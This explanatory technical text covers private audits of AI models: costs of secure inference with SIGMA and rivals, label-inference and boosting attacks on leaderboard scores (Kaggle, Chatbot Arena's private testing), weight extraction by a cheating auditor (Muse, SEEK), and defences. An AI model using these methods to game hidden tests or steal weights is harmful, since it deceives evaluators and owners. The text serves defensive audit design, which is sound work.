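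Both sides have to approve each evaluation, and the platform posts the result on a public leaderboard.

Rajore and colleagues also propose a way to check the quality of a hidden test, which Buchsbaum and colleagues had left for later work. The auditor publishes a commitment to every item, and an outside reviewer inspects 100 items chosen at random. If fewer than 95% of the items are sound, the chance that all 100 pass is below 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The inspection reveals those 100 items to the reviewer. The auditor must also prove that the evaluation used the committed items, which requires a zero-knowledge proof in the cryptographic approach.

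### Comparing numbers with keys

The cryptographic option uses SIGMA, a GPU-based system in which the two parties publish every hidden number with a random mask added (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, *Sigma*, 2024). For example, if all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, the hidden number is 7 and the mask is 58, both parties see 65, but neither knows the mask.

An activation function such as ReLU depends on whether the hidden number is non-negative, which here means below 50. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) gives a rule for computing this from the published number. The parties check whether the published number is below 8 (the last two digits of 58 + 50) and whether it is below the mask, 58. A third bit records whether 58 + 50 exceeds 99, so here it is 1. The XOR of the three bits is the answer.

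| Hidden number | Published | Below 8? | Below 58? | Carry | Non-negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −3, stored as 97 | 55 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The thresholds have to stay secret because anyone who knows the 58 can subtract it from 65 to recover the hidden value. To protect them, a trusted dealer, who chose the mask, uses function secret sharing to split each comparison into two keys. Each party applies its key to 65 and gets a share of the answer without sending a message.

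The simplest key would be a list of 100 bits, one for each number the parties might publish. The dealer gives one party random bits and the other the same bits XORed with the right answers, and both look up entry 65. But SIGMA uses 48-bit numbers for Llama2-7B, so the list would need 281 trillion entries.

Function secret sharing compresses the list into a tree. Each party starts with a random seed and uses the AES cipher to derive two new seeds at every fork, one for each half of the remaining numbers. The key contains a correction for every level, which makes the two parties' seeds agree everywhere except on the path to the secret threshold. For each branch, the parties also hold shares of a bit that is 1 only if the threshold lies in that branch. To test whether 65 is below the threshold, they combine the bits of the few branches that cover the numbers above 65. A key for one secret 48-bit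 number takes about 700 bytes, according to Gupta and colleagues' formula.

SiLU, the activation function in Llama2, equals ReLU minus a small correction. The correction is the same for x and −x (0.238 for both 2 and −2) and practically zero beyond 16, so SIGMA looks it up in a table with 1,024 entries. In SIGMA's CPU version, the parties exchange 58 bytes for one SiLU, compared with about 410 for a GELU in BumbleBee. But each SiLU uses up 1.46 kilobytes of keys, so a 128-token input to Llama2-7B, which requires 45 million SiLUs, uses up about 66 gigabytes of keys for SiLU alone.

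Like CrypTFlow2, SIGMA cuts off surplus digits exactly, so its output matches the fixed-point model's bit for bit. On LAMBADA, a next-word prediction test with 5,153 passages, Llama2-7B scored 69.92% with SIGMA and 70.17% in ordinary arithmetic, a difference of 13 passages. On a smaller test with 408 items, BERT-base scored 87.25% with SIGMA and 84.31% without. Because the scores can differ, the parties should agree beforehand to audit the fixed-point model.

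### The dealer is a third party

The dealer never receives the weights or the test items, but it knows every mask. If either party passes it the published numbers, it can subtract the masks and recover both. An auditor could therefore collude with the dealer to take the model, or an owner could do so to read the test.

Lu and colleagues therefore call this setting "(2+1)-PC" and don't count SIGMA as a true two-party system. SIGMA, the version Rajore and colleagues timed, does require trust in another entity, although they describe their cryptographic option as requiring none. Gupta and colleagues use a dealer, though they mention that two parties could generate such keys themselves with another protocol.

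Two parties who agree on a dealer could also ask it to act as a referee and run the model for them, as in TRUCE's third arrangement. A dealer needs less trust than a referee because it learns nothing unless one side helps it, and it can delete the masks before the audit starts. Both parties and the dealer must follow the protocol, because SIGMA provides only semi-honest security.

### 17.6 hours for LAMBADA

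Rajore and colleagues tested the last three arrangements on cloud machines with one H100 GPU each. SIGMA used two of these machines, connected at 24 gigabits per second. The times below are per item.

| Model and test | Items | In the clear | Enclave | SIGMA | Traffic per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SST2 | 1,821 | 0.00137 s | 0.00161 s | 1.322 s | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata, IndicXNLI | 5,010 | 0.00832 s | 0.00845 s | 12.157 s | 15.1 GB |
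| Llama2-7B, LAMBADA | 5,153 | 0.05298 s | 0.05354 s | 12.269 s | 38.6 GB |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 10,000 | 0.00055 s | 0.00058 s | 0.329 s | 0.3 GB |

For Llama2-7B, the whole test takes

5,153 × 12.269 s = 63,222 s,

or 17.6 hours. In the clear it takes four and a half minutes, and the enclave adds about three seconds. The total traffic with SIGMA is 198,997 gigabytes, which would take more than 18 days to send over a 1-gigabit line.

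The 17.6 hours is an average multiplied by the number of items. Rajore and colleagues timed ten 100-token samples in the clear and in the enclave, but they don't state how many samples they used for SIGMA.

Llama2-7B runs about 232 times slower under SIGMA than it does unprotected, but this ratio depends heavily on how fast the unprotected model runs. Airavata, a Hindi model of the same size, takes almost exactly as long as Llama2-7B under SIGMA but runs six times faster unprotected, so SIGMA slows it down 1,461 times. Gupta and colleagues report a slowdown of only 73 times for a 7-billion-parameter model, because their unprotected version took 0.37 seconds.

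Sending 38.6 gigabytes in 12.269 seconds requires 25.2 gigabits per second, slightly more than the connection can carry in one direction. The figures are consistent only if the 38.6 gigabytes includes traffic in both directions, or if the traffic and the times come from inputs of different lengths.

Gupta and colleagues report only 12.07 gigabytes of traffic for the same model with 128 tokens, and they write that LAMBADA's inputs are shorter than 180 tokens. If their figure covers traffic in only one direction, as Ma and colleagues' figures do, an input padded to 180 tokens would require about 35 gigabytes in both directions, close to the 38.6 gigabytes in TRUCE. Padding every passage to that length would also make the test take longer than 17.6 hours.

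### The missing keys

The time and traffic figures in TRUCE cannot include the dealer's keys. Gupta and colleagues put the keys for one 128-token input to Llama2-7B at 255 gigabytes, and each party needs its own set. A 24-gigabit-per-second line can deliver at most 37 gigabytes in the 12.269 seconds that TRUCE reports.

On the researchers' own hardware, the dealer took 20 seconds to generate the keys for one item and would need 217 seconds to send them over a 9.4-gigabit connection. The online phase took 23 seconds. Including key generation and transfer makes each item take about 11 times as long as the online phase alone.

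The parties can use each key only once, so 5,153 items of 128 tokens require 1,316 terabytes of keys for each party. The dealer needs five days to deliver them if it can send to each party at a full 24 gigabits per second, or four months at 1 gigabit per second. The keys don't depend on the weights or the test items, so the dealer could also send them on hard drives, using about 55 drives of 24 terabytes for each party.

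The parties might be able to reuse some of this material. Ma and colleagues measured SIGMA's keys for LLaMA-7B at 71.6 gigabytes for 16 tokens, 95.7 for 32 and 146.1 for 64. Each further token adds about 1.5 gigabytes, so about 48 gigabytes don't depend on the input's length. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed part is about 57 gigabytes. Both fixed parts are roughly 7 bytes per parameter, so they probably consist of masks for the weights. The weights stay the same throughout an audit, so in principle the dealer could send the fixed part once, saving nearly a fifth of the 255 gigabytes.

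### The same test without a dealer

BumbleBee needs no dealer. It takes 7.96 minutes and transfers 6.27 gigabytes per token for LLaMA-7B, so the 5,153 items would take about 29 days on one pair of machines and generate 32 terabytes of traffic.

This estimate isn't directly comparable with the 17.6 hours, because BumbleBee's prompt had 8 tokens, while TRUCE timed 100. If all the work grew in proportion to the prompt, the test would take almost a year. Some of the work, such as preparing the weights, doesn't grow, so the true figure should lie between the two estimates.

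BumbleBee also ran on different hardware, without GPUs and over a 1-gigabit connection. A faster connection would help little, since sending 6.27 gigabytes at 1 gigabit per second takes only 50 of the eight minutes' 480 seconds. With 29 pairs of machines, the 8-token version could finish in a day.

On the same 1-gigabit connection, SIGMA would lose much of its advantage. Its keys for a 16-token prompt would take almost ten minutes to arrive, longer than BumbleBee's entire run with 8 tokens. For BERT-base with 128 tokens, Lu and colleagues estimate about 4 minutes for SIGMA, including key delivery, compared with 2.55 minutes for BumbleBee.

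### A rough bill

Cloud prices vary by provider and contract, so this estimate assumes round rates of $7 an hour for a machine with an H100, $3 an hour for a 64-processor machine without a GPU, and 5 cents per gigabyte sent between cloud companies.

| Part of the audit | Time | Data | Machines | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B in the clear | 4.6 min | 26 GB | $0.53 | $1.30 |
| SIGMA, online phase | 17.6 hours | 199 TB | $250 | $9,950 |
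| SIGMA, delivery of keys | 5.1 days | 2,632 TB | $1,700 | $131,600 |
| BumbleBee, 8-token prompts | 28.5 days | 32 TB | $4,100 | $1,600 |

The third row assumes that both parties' GPU machines sit idle while the keys arrive. Even so, the machines account for only a small part of SIGMA's cost, and data transfer accounts for almost all the rest. At these rates, BumbleBee costs less than SIGMA for very short prompts, but it takes a month to run.

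If all the machines are in one data centre, transfers usually cost little or nothing. SIGMA then costs about $2,000, plus a few hundred dollars for generating the keys. But the auditor's machine, the owner's machine and perhaps the dealer's all belong to the same cloud company. If that company can read their memory, it can combine the shares, so the parties again depend on a third party, which they meant to avoid.

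### Seventy billion parameters

Llama2-7B is small by current standards. A model built like Llama2-70B has 80 layers instead of 32 and ten times as many weights, and it applies SiLU 6.5 times as often per token. In Gupta and colleagues' measurements, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters multiplied SIGMA's time, traffic and keys by about 1.6, so all three grow somewhat more slowly than the number of parameters. It is therefore a reasonable guess that the larger model would need seven times as much of each as the 7B model.

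At that rate, the LAMBADA test would take five days online and 1.4 petabytes of traffic, and each party would need 9 petabytes of keys. At 8 bytes each, the weights would take up 560 gigabytes and no longer fit in one GPU, so the parties would have to use several or keep loading weights from ordinary memory.

Reasoning models take much longer to audit. Ma and colleagues timed LLaMA-7B on 16, 32 and 64 tokens, using both SIGMA and their own system. Extrapolating either set of timings to a single token gives about 4.6 seconds per pass, nearly all of it for work that doesn't depend on the number of tokens. If each of the 5,153 answers has 1,000 tokens and each pass handles only one new token, one answer would take 77 minutes and the whole test nine months. The 70B model, with ten times the weights, would take seven and a half years.

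Running many answers side by side cuts this sharply, because the parties can process one token from each answer in the same pass. In FuseFSS, each additional token took about 0.075 seconds. For the 70B model, 5.15 million tokens would then take

5,153,000 × 0.075 s × 6.5 = 2.5 million s,

or 29 days. This assumes enough GPU memory for a large batch, and it leaves out the growing work of attention as the answers get longer.

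Batching doesn't reduce the part of the keys that each token uses up. FuseFSS needs about 1.4 gigabytes of keys per token for LLaMA-7B and 9 for the larger model, which comes to 46 petabytes per party for the whole test. Delivering one party's set over a 24-gigabit-per-second connection would take six months, and at 5 cents a gigabyte the two sets would cost $4.6 million.

Distance between the two parties adds a separate delay. Gupta and colleagues also timed SIGMA over a connection with a 60-millisecond round trip, and their results for different models fit a wait of about 3 seconds per layer, beyond the time for sending data and computing. At that rate, a model with 80 layers would wait four minutes per token, or nearly three days for a 1,000-token answer. Answers generated in parallel can share this wait.

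### Hidden experts

Many large models are mixtures of experts. In some of their layers, a small network (the router) picks a few blocks of weights (the experts) to use for each token, and the model skips the rest. For example, a model might have 700 billion parameters but use only 70 billion for any one token.

An audit would have to hide which experts the router chooses. Tokens on similar subjects may go to the same experts, so the choices could reveal to the owner what a question is about. They could also reveal something about the weights to the auditor. The simplest solution is to run every expert and multiply the unwanted results by a hidden zero, but the parties would then do about ten times as much work, equivalent to running a 700-billion-parameter model. Delivering the keys for the reasoning test would take five years instead of six months.

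With thousands of tokens in a batch, the parties could instead sort them by expert under secure computation and give every expert room for the same number of tokens. If each expert had twice as much room as it needed on average, the work of running the experts would roughly double instead of rising tenfold. The protocol would have to choose the highest-scoring experts and sort the tokens without either party seeing the results, and Ma and colleagues leave both operations to other protocols. A popular expert could also run out of room. Dropping the surplus tokens would change the model, and adding room only when needed would reveal something about the test.

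### What faster GPUs can't fix

Ma and colleagues reran SIGMA on Blackwell GPUs, two generations newer than those in the original tests. BERT-base took 1.61 seconds instead of 1.72, and GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, took 6.3 instead of 7.2. In the original tests, moving data took longer than computation. For BERT-large, moving keys from ordinary memory into the GPU took half the time, and traffic between the parties took another 28%. A faster link between memory and GPU would shorten the key transfer, but new processors alone do little to speed up either step.

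Better protocols have helped more. SIGMA uses a separate hand-designed protocol for each nonlinear function, while FuseFSS translates all of them into the same two steps. The first step makes every comparison the function needs, and the second looks up the coefficients for the right piece of its curve. On the same GPUs, BERT and GPT-style models ran 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast with FuseFSS as with SIGMA, with 9 to 16% less online traffic and 20 to 24% smaller keys. The gains were smaller for LLaMA-7B, which ran 1.22 times as fast with 64 tokens, while its keys shrank by 8%, from 146 to 134 gigabytes. FuseFSS normally treats the weights as public, but Ma and colleagues state that it also works with secret weights.

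Homomorphic encryption benefits more directly from faster GPUs, because it spends most of its time on computation. Fan and colleagues report 366 seconds for Llama-3-8B with 128 tokens on one H100. At that speed, 5,153 items would take 22 days and cost about $3,700 at the rate assumed above. An earlier system, THOR, took 1,652 seconds on the same GPU, so better software alone made the calculation 4.5 times as fast. Cerium reduced the time to 43 seconds with eight newer GPUs. None of these systems needs a dealer to supply petabytes of keys, although protecting the weights as well would require extra computation.

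*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) considers cryptographic methods in general far from practical. For comparison, it cites PipeLLM, a system for GPU enclaves that loses less than 20% of its throughput on models with 13 to 175 billion parameters.

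## How a Kaggle contestant read hidden labels from a score

An auditor who releases only a score can still reveal part of the test. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) reports getting a perfect score in a medical imaging contest without training a classifier or even downloading the images. Contestants on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, had to sort 512 images of the cervix into three classes. Whitehill ranked 4th out of 848, tied with several others.

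Kaggle scored the entries by log-loss. Contestants submitted a probability for every class of every image. The log-loss is the average of −ln p over the images, where p is the probability given to the correct class, so a perfect entry scores 0.

Suppose a contestant gives all three classes a probability of 1/3 on 511 of the images. Each of these images adds ln 3 to the total, whatever its label. On the remaining image, the contestant enters 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The score is then 1.0978 if the correct class is the first, 1.0988 if it is the second and 1.0996 if it is the third, so the contestant can read the label from the score.

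Whitehill probed up to six images at a time, using probabilities that gave a different score for each of the 3⁶ = 729 possible label combinations. A program then tried all 729 to find the one that matched the score. Kaggle allowed five entries a day, and after 98 rounds Whitehill had all 512 labels and a log-loss of 0.00000. Kaggle based the final ranking on a second-stage test set four times as large. Whitehill had no labels for the new images and fell to 225th place.

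### All the labels from one score

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) uses prime numbers to show that a single entry is enough in principle. In an example with three items and yes-or-no labels, written as 1 and 0, the contestant predicts label 1 with odds of 2, 3 and 5 to one, and the true labels are (1, 0, 1).

| Item | Odds of label 1 | Probability of label 1 | True label | Probability given to true label |
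|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5/6 | 1 | 5/6 |

The last column multiplies to 10/72. The denominator is always 3·4·6 = 72, while the numerator is the product of the primes whose items have label 1. The log-loss is −ln(10/72)/3 = 0.658, and the contestant reverses the calculation:

72 · e^(−3 · 0.658) ≈ 10 = 2 · 5.

Only the first and third items can have label 1, because every whole number has just one factorisation into primes.

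The eight possible label combinations give eight different scores, which stay distinct after rounding to one decimal. But each additional item doubles the number of combinations, and the scores soon become too close for a computer to tell apart. In simulations with double-precision numbers, the one-entry attack recovered every label for up to 10 items and failed completely beyond 47. An attack using one entry for every five items recovered all 25,000 labels in a set of film reviews.

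Adding noise to the score doesn't reliably stop the attack. Log-loss has no upper limit, so a contestant can submit extreme odds that spread the possible scores further apart than the noise. Aggarwal and colleagues used one entry to recover all the labels for 12 items when the noise was at most 0.01, 8 items at 0.1 and 6 items at 1, which is about as large as the score. With more entries, they recovered longer lists at all three noise levels.

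Releasing a second measure makes the labels easier to recover. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a contestant predicts probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for three test cases. The labels (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) give the same log-loss, but the AUROC is undefined for the first and 1 for the second.

### How much an accuracy score can reveal

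Accuracy reveals much less. A score over n items can take only n + 1 values, so it carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 12.3 bits for the 5,153 items in the LAMBADA test. If the answers are yes or no and equally likely, the labels contain 5,153 bits, so learning them all takes at least 418 scores. Random guesses nearly always score close to 50%, so their scores carry only about 7.2 bits each, which raises the minimum to about 715.

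But a contestant can get a misleadingly high score without learning all the labels. In the majority attack, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call a boosting attack, the contestant submits random lists of answers and keeps those that score above one half. For each item, the contestant then takes the answer that most of these lists give. Here is a case with five items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Correct |
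|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| List A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| List B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| List C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Blum and Hardt prove that k submissions on n items raise the score by an amount of order √(k/n). The contestant can also use a list that scores below one half by reversing all its answers. With these reversals, a normal approximation gives a gain of about √(k/n)/π when k is much smaller than n. For 1,000 submissions on 1,000 items, the full approximation predicts a score of 79%. Zheng (2015) simulated this case in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* and reached about 80%.

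The true accuracy stays at 50% because random answers carry no information about the subject. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The attack raised the score on those 4,000, but the final entry did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

Tests with more answer options are harder to game. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that the extra bits in each label explain only part of the added difficulty.

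*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) then worked out how much overfitting is possible for any number of scores, items and answer options. The yes-or-no figures therefore overstate the overfitting possible on a multiple-choice test.

### When the owner can't see the questions

A Kaggle contestant has the test inputs and submits a list of answers, whereas the model owner in a private audit doesn't have the inputs and must supply a model, which the protocol runs on each hidden question separately. None of these papers reports testing its attack inside a secure two-party protocol, so the estimates below are calculated from the published methods.

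The prime attack mostly fails in this setting, because the owner can't assign odds of 2 to the first question and 3 to the second without a way to tell the questions apart. In *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions*, Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) consider contests in which the contestant submits a model and sees neither inputs nor labels. They design a network that ignores its input and always gives an output chosen in advance, and they show how to attach it to any other network. If the auditor released a score for each item, this network would reveal every label. With one score for the whole test, it reveals only how many items have each label. For example, if the model gives odds of 2 on every item, the log-loss is ln 3 − s · ln 2, where s is the share of items with label 1. A log-loss of 0.70 then means s is about 58%.

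The majority attack does carry over. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) replaces the random lists with random functions, which give an arbitrary but consistent answer to any input. An owner could submit models that choose "yes" or "no" from a scrambled version of the question's text, then build a final model that takes their majority vote. The final model would score too high on the hidden test, even though the owner would still not know any question or label.

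Secure inference is slow, which limits this attack. The table assumes a yes-or-no test with 5,153 items and a running time of 17.6 hours, which is how long SIGMA takes to run Llama2-7B on LAMBADA.

| Scored runs | Expected score of the majority vote | Online time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 7 days |
| 100 | 54.4% | 73 days |
| 1,000 | 63.7% | 2 years |

Small models offer less protection because they run faster. At Gazelle's speed on the small digit classifier, 1,000 runs of 5,000 images each would take less than two days.

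The final model must also contain all the random functions it combines, and the auditor would notice the change in architecture. To avoid this, the owner could make different small random changes to its real model's weights in each run, then average the changes that raised the score. This would probably work more slowly, since small changes affect only the questions where the model's top answers were nearly tied. Some of the gain might be real improvement rather than overfitting, but the score alone doesn't show how much.

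An owner can also check whether the test includes a particular question, perhaps from an old public exam, by comparing two nearly identical models, as in the attack on fairness scores. The models differ only in their answer to that question. If the first gets 3,561 items right and the second gets 3,560, the test includes the question and the first model's answer is correct. If the counts are equal, either the test doesn't include the question or both answers are wrong.

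On a test with short written answers, the owner can check many guesses about the test's contents at once. It submits a model that answers 1,000 old exam questions correctly and writes nonsense for everything else, and the score shows how many of the 1,000 are in the test. Similarly, the score of a model that answers only questions about kidneys would give a minimum number of questions on that topic. The auditor would probably notice such low scores and refuse further runs, but changing a single answer would leave the score looking normal.

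Copying the whole test this way is unrealistic. If a question has 400 characters and English carries roughly one bit per character, 5,153 questions contain about two million bits. At 12.3 bits per score, the owner would need at least 167,000 runs.

### Private test runs on Chatbot Arena

Without any of these tricks, an owner can still benefit from repeated testing by trying several versions of its model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found companies testing many versions privately on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The site did not require companies to publish all their results.

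Singh and colleagues could not measure how much Meta gained because they had no access to the private scores, so they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097. A company that publishes the higher rating gains from luck when the copies are identical, and from a mixture of luck and quality when the versions differ.

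They also simulated testing more versions, but the paper's results are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The researchers acknowledge that most of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

The gain from picking the best of many versions would be fairly small on a hidden test with 5,153 items. Suppose 27 versions all have a true accuracy of 70%, and for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the items. The best of the 27 would score about 0.6 percentage points too high on average, or 1.3 points if their errors were independent. Either gain could change the order of two closely matched models.

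Companies with models on Chatbot Arena also receive visitors' questions. A private audit would prevent this. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to fix the number of runs in advance. Singh and colleagues recommend a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. A limit works only if the auditor knows who controls each model, because an owner could submit more models through a subsidiary or a partner. A limit also doesn't make log-loss safe to report, since one score can reveal several labels.

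The auditor can also require the owner to commit to all its models before seeing any score, so that the owner can't use one score to design the next model. For models fixed in advance, Blum and Hardt give a standard formula for the largest gap between score and true accuracy. With 5,153 items and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 1.9 points for a single model, or 2.8 points for 100 models at once. But the owner can still pick the best of the 100, and some of them may be probes for particular questions. The auditor also needs a protocol that checks whether the owner uses the committed weights.

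Rounding the score helps defend against log-loss attacks. Whitehill simulated a 2,048-item contest that scored only a fixed, secret subset of 512 items. The attack probed four items at a time, and random guessing would have got 33.3% of the labels right.

| Decimals in the score | Labels recovered correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
| 5 | 93.6% |

The simulation also shows that hiding which items count is a weak defence if the subset stays the same.

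Rounding is less useful for accuracy. Blum and Hardt prove that the majority attack still works if the scores are off by up to 1/√n, which is 1.4 points for 5,153 items, so rounding to the nearest percentage point does not stop it. Rounding usually hides a change in a single answer, but an owner can add deliberate mistakes until the score is just above a rounding boundary, where one more wrong answer changes the published number. Publishing only ranks has a similar weakness. Zheng shows that a contestant with two accounts can change one answer at a time, watch which account ranks higher, and eventually reach a perfect score.

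Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the owner's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of one point, a score of 70.2% is published as 70%. If the owner's next model scores 70.9%, the published score stays at 70%, and the owner learns only that the model didn't beat it by a full point. A score of 71.4% would raise it to 71%. Random models rarely beat the previous best by enough, so the majority attack soon stops getting useful feedback. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary scores.

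The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is weak for a test of this size. Even with the best choice of margin, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only that, after 100 runs, the published score is within about 19 points of the best model's true accuracy, at 95% confidence. Zheng adds that the guarantee gets weaker as the number of accounts grows, and that the Ladder gives no protection if every submission comes from a new account.

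Hardt found that a contestant can keep getting feedback by first giving wrong answers to questions it finds easy, then correcting a few more of them in each round, so that every submission can set a new record. In Hardt's simulations, random noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly stopped this attack. For n = 5,153 items, that is 4.2 percentage points, which would hide most differences between competing models.

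Differential privacy has a different goal, hiding the effect of any single test item, and needs far less noise. Changing one item changes the accuracy on n items by at most 1/n, so the parties can add noise of scale 1/(nε), where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, replacing one item changes the probability of any published score by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. The noise is then about 0.0002, or one answer in 5,153, while the sampling error of the test is about 0.006. An owner comparing 3,561 correct answers with 3,560 could no longer be sure that the suspected question made the difference.

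This noise is about 200 times smaller than the amount Hardt needed, so it barely affects the majority attack. The owner can also average it away over repeated runs. To keep a total ε of 1 over 100 runs, the simplest accounting requires 100 times as much noise in each run, or 1.9 points. Facts about many items at once, such as the share of questions on kidneys, remain visible. Log-loss needs more noise than accuracy because one item can change it more. If the auditor caps probabilities at 10⁻¹⁵, as some contests do, the noise scale for a single run is 0.0067, compared with 0.0002 for accuracy. The parties must generate the noise jointly inside the protocol, since a party that knew the noise could subtract it.

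Whitehill recommends basing the final result only on items that no earlier score has covered. A model built by majority vote would score only about 50% on such items. The auditor could set aside half of the 5,153 questions for a single final run, but the sampling error of the result would rise from 0.006 to 0.009, and the next audit would need new questions.

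## Muse, SEEK and Fusion when a party breaks the rules

The attacks on published scores work even if both sides follow the protocol exactly, but a party that breaks it can do much more. Nearly all the systems described so far, from MiniONN to SIGMA, offer only semi-honest security, so they can't detect a party that enters a wrong number halfway through. This weakness can let a dishonest auditor steal the weights or a dishonest owner raise the score.

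### An auditor who shifts hidden values

In this example, arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, and the numbers from 50 up stand for negatives. The owner's share is 58 and the auditor's is 39, so the hidden input to a ReLU is 97, which stands for −3. ReLU should turn −3 into 0. But if the auditor enters 49 instead of 39, the hidden input becomes 7, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The auditor then subtracts 10 from its share of the result, which makes the hidden number −3 again. The owner doesn't notice, because a shifted share looks as random as an honest one.

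The auditor has in effect switched off the ReLU. Without its activation functions, a network is only a system of linear equations, and someone with enough inputs and outputs can solve for the weights. Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues published this attack in *Muse* (2021). *MUSE*, a talk about the same work by Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues (2021), lists vulnerable protocols including MiniONN, Gazelle, Delphi and CrypTFlow2, the protocol used in the chest X-ray test.

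The attack recovers the weights exactly and needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack that used ordinary queries. It requires the raw scores. In a network with n classes, each query returns n scores, so Chen and Fan calculate that the attack needs one query for every n parameters. A network with ten classes and a million parameters would take about 100,000 queries.

SEEK, Chen and Fan's 2022 attack, needs only the predicted class. It starts from a point where two classes tie, so that a tiny change can flip the label. The auditor shifts a hidden value and checks the label to see whether the shift passed through the ReLU. After many such tests, the auditor can work out the weights. The attack handles each layer separately, so it also works on deep networks. Chen and Fan tested it on ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier with 11.7 million parameters. It took 45.8 queries per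 parameter, and the recovered weights were off by 0.004% on average.

Extracting the whole network would take 536 million queries, or 17 years at one per second, although several machines could work on different layers at once. A test of 5,000 items would reveal only about 109 parameters, so limiting the number of items is a good defence against SEEK if the auditor receives only labels. Giving the auditor raw scores is far more dangerous. If Muse's rate held for a network of this size with 1,000 classes, 5,000 queries would give the auditor five million equations for 11.7 million unknowns.

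### What an honest auditor can copy

An auditor who follows the protocol can still learn about the model from its answers. Chen and Fan compare their attack with earlier ones that use only ordinary queries. The comparison includes no attacks after 2020, so it may understate what query-only attacks can do now.

| Method | Auditor receives | Queries per parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training an imitation | labels | far fewer than 1 | similar behaviour, any depth |
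| Solving for the weights | raw scores | about 200 | equivalent network, up to 4 layers |
| Muse's attack | raw scores | 1 / number of classes | exact weights, up to 10 layers |
| SEEK | labels | about 50 | near-exact weights, any depth |

Training an imitation of the model takes the fewest queries when the auditor gets only labels, but the imitation matches the original only on inputs like those it was trained on. An auditor who breaks the protocol gets the actual weights, even for networks too deep for the older equation-solving methods.

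Releasing only an aggregate score limits what either kind of auditor can learn. A label from 1,000 classes carries at most 10 bits, so 5,000 labels carry up to 50,000 bits. One accuracy score over 5,000 items carries at most 12.3 bits, about 4,000 times less. At 16 bits per parameter, ResNet-18's weights hold 187 million bits, so learning them all would take at least 15 million scores. This estimate assumes the auditor's cheating only shifts hidden values and exposes nothing besides the score.

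According to Chen and Fan, shuffling the hidden values before each activation makes SEEK harder by only a constant factor. Running the whole network under homomorphic encryption, as NEXUS does, prevents the attack because the auditor never handles an intermediate value. Putting the whole network into garbled circuits also prevents it. Most attempts to stop the attack, however, keep the shares but make tampering detectable.

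### A tag on every share

The owner chooses a secret key, say 17. For every hidden value, the parties hold shares of the value itself and of its authentication tag, which is 17 times the value. This time the arithmetic wraps around at 101, a prime number. If the hidden value is 29, its tag is 17·29 = 493, which wraps around to 89.

Now the auditor adds 10 to its share, which changes the hidden value to 39. The correct tag would be 57, so the auditor also needs to add 69 to its share of the tag (17·10 = 170, which counts as 69). Without the key, it can only guess, and a guess succeeds about once in 100 tries, or about once in 18 trillion with a 44-bit prime. The owner checks all the tags together at the end and withholds its share of the result if the check fails.

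Muse, by Lehmkuhl and colleagues, adds such tags to Delphi. The activations were the difficult part because in Delphi the auditor gets its keys for the garbled circuits by oblivious transfer, which can't check whether the auditor is requesting the keys that match its real share. Muse releases the keys only if the share has a valid tag.

The online phase became 1.7 to 2.2 times slower, with 1.4 times the traffic. An audit also has to count preprocessing. Srinivasan and colleagues report that preprocessing took about 2.2 times as long as in Delphi and required 20 times the traffic. If that traffic ratio held for the 32-layer network that needed 26 terabytes of garbled circuits for 5,000 images, the same test would need more than 500 terabytes.

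Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *SIMC 2.0* that activations account for almost 99% of Muse's traffic. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reduced the total traffic by a factor of 23 to 29 and ran up to 11.4 times as fast as Muse. Multiplying by the secret key inside a garbled circuit takes many gates. SIMC avoids this by using the circuit's output keys to encrypt the pieces of the tag, so the auditor can decrypt only the pieces that match the real output.

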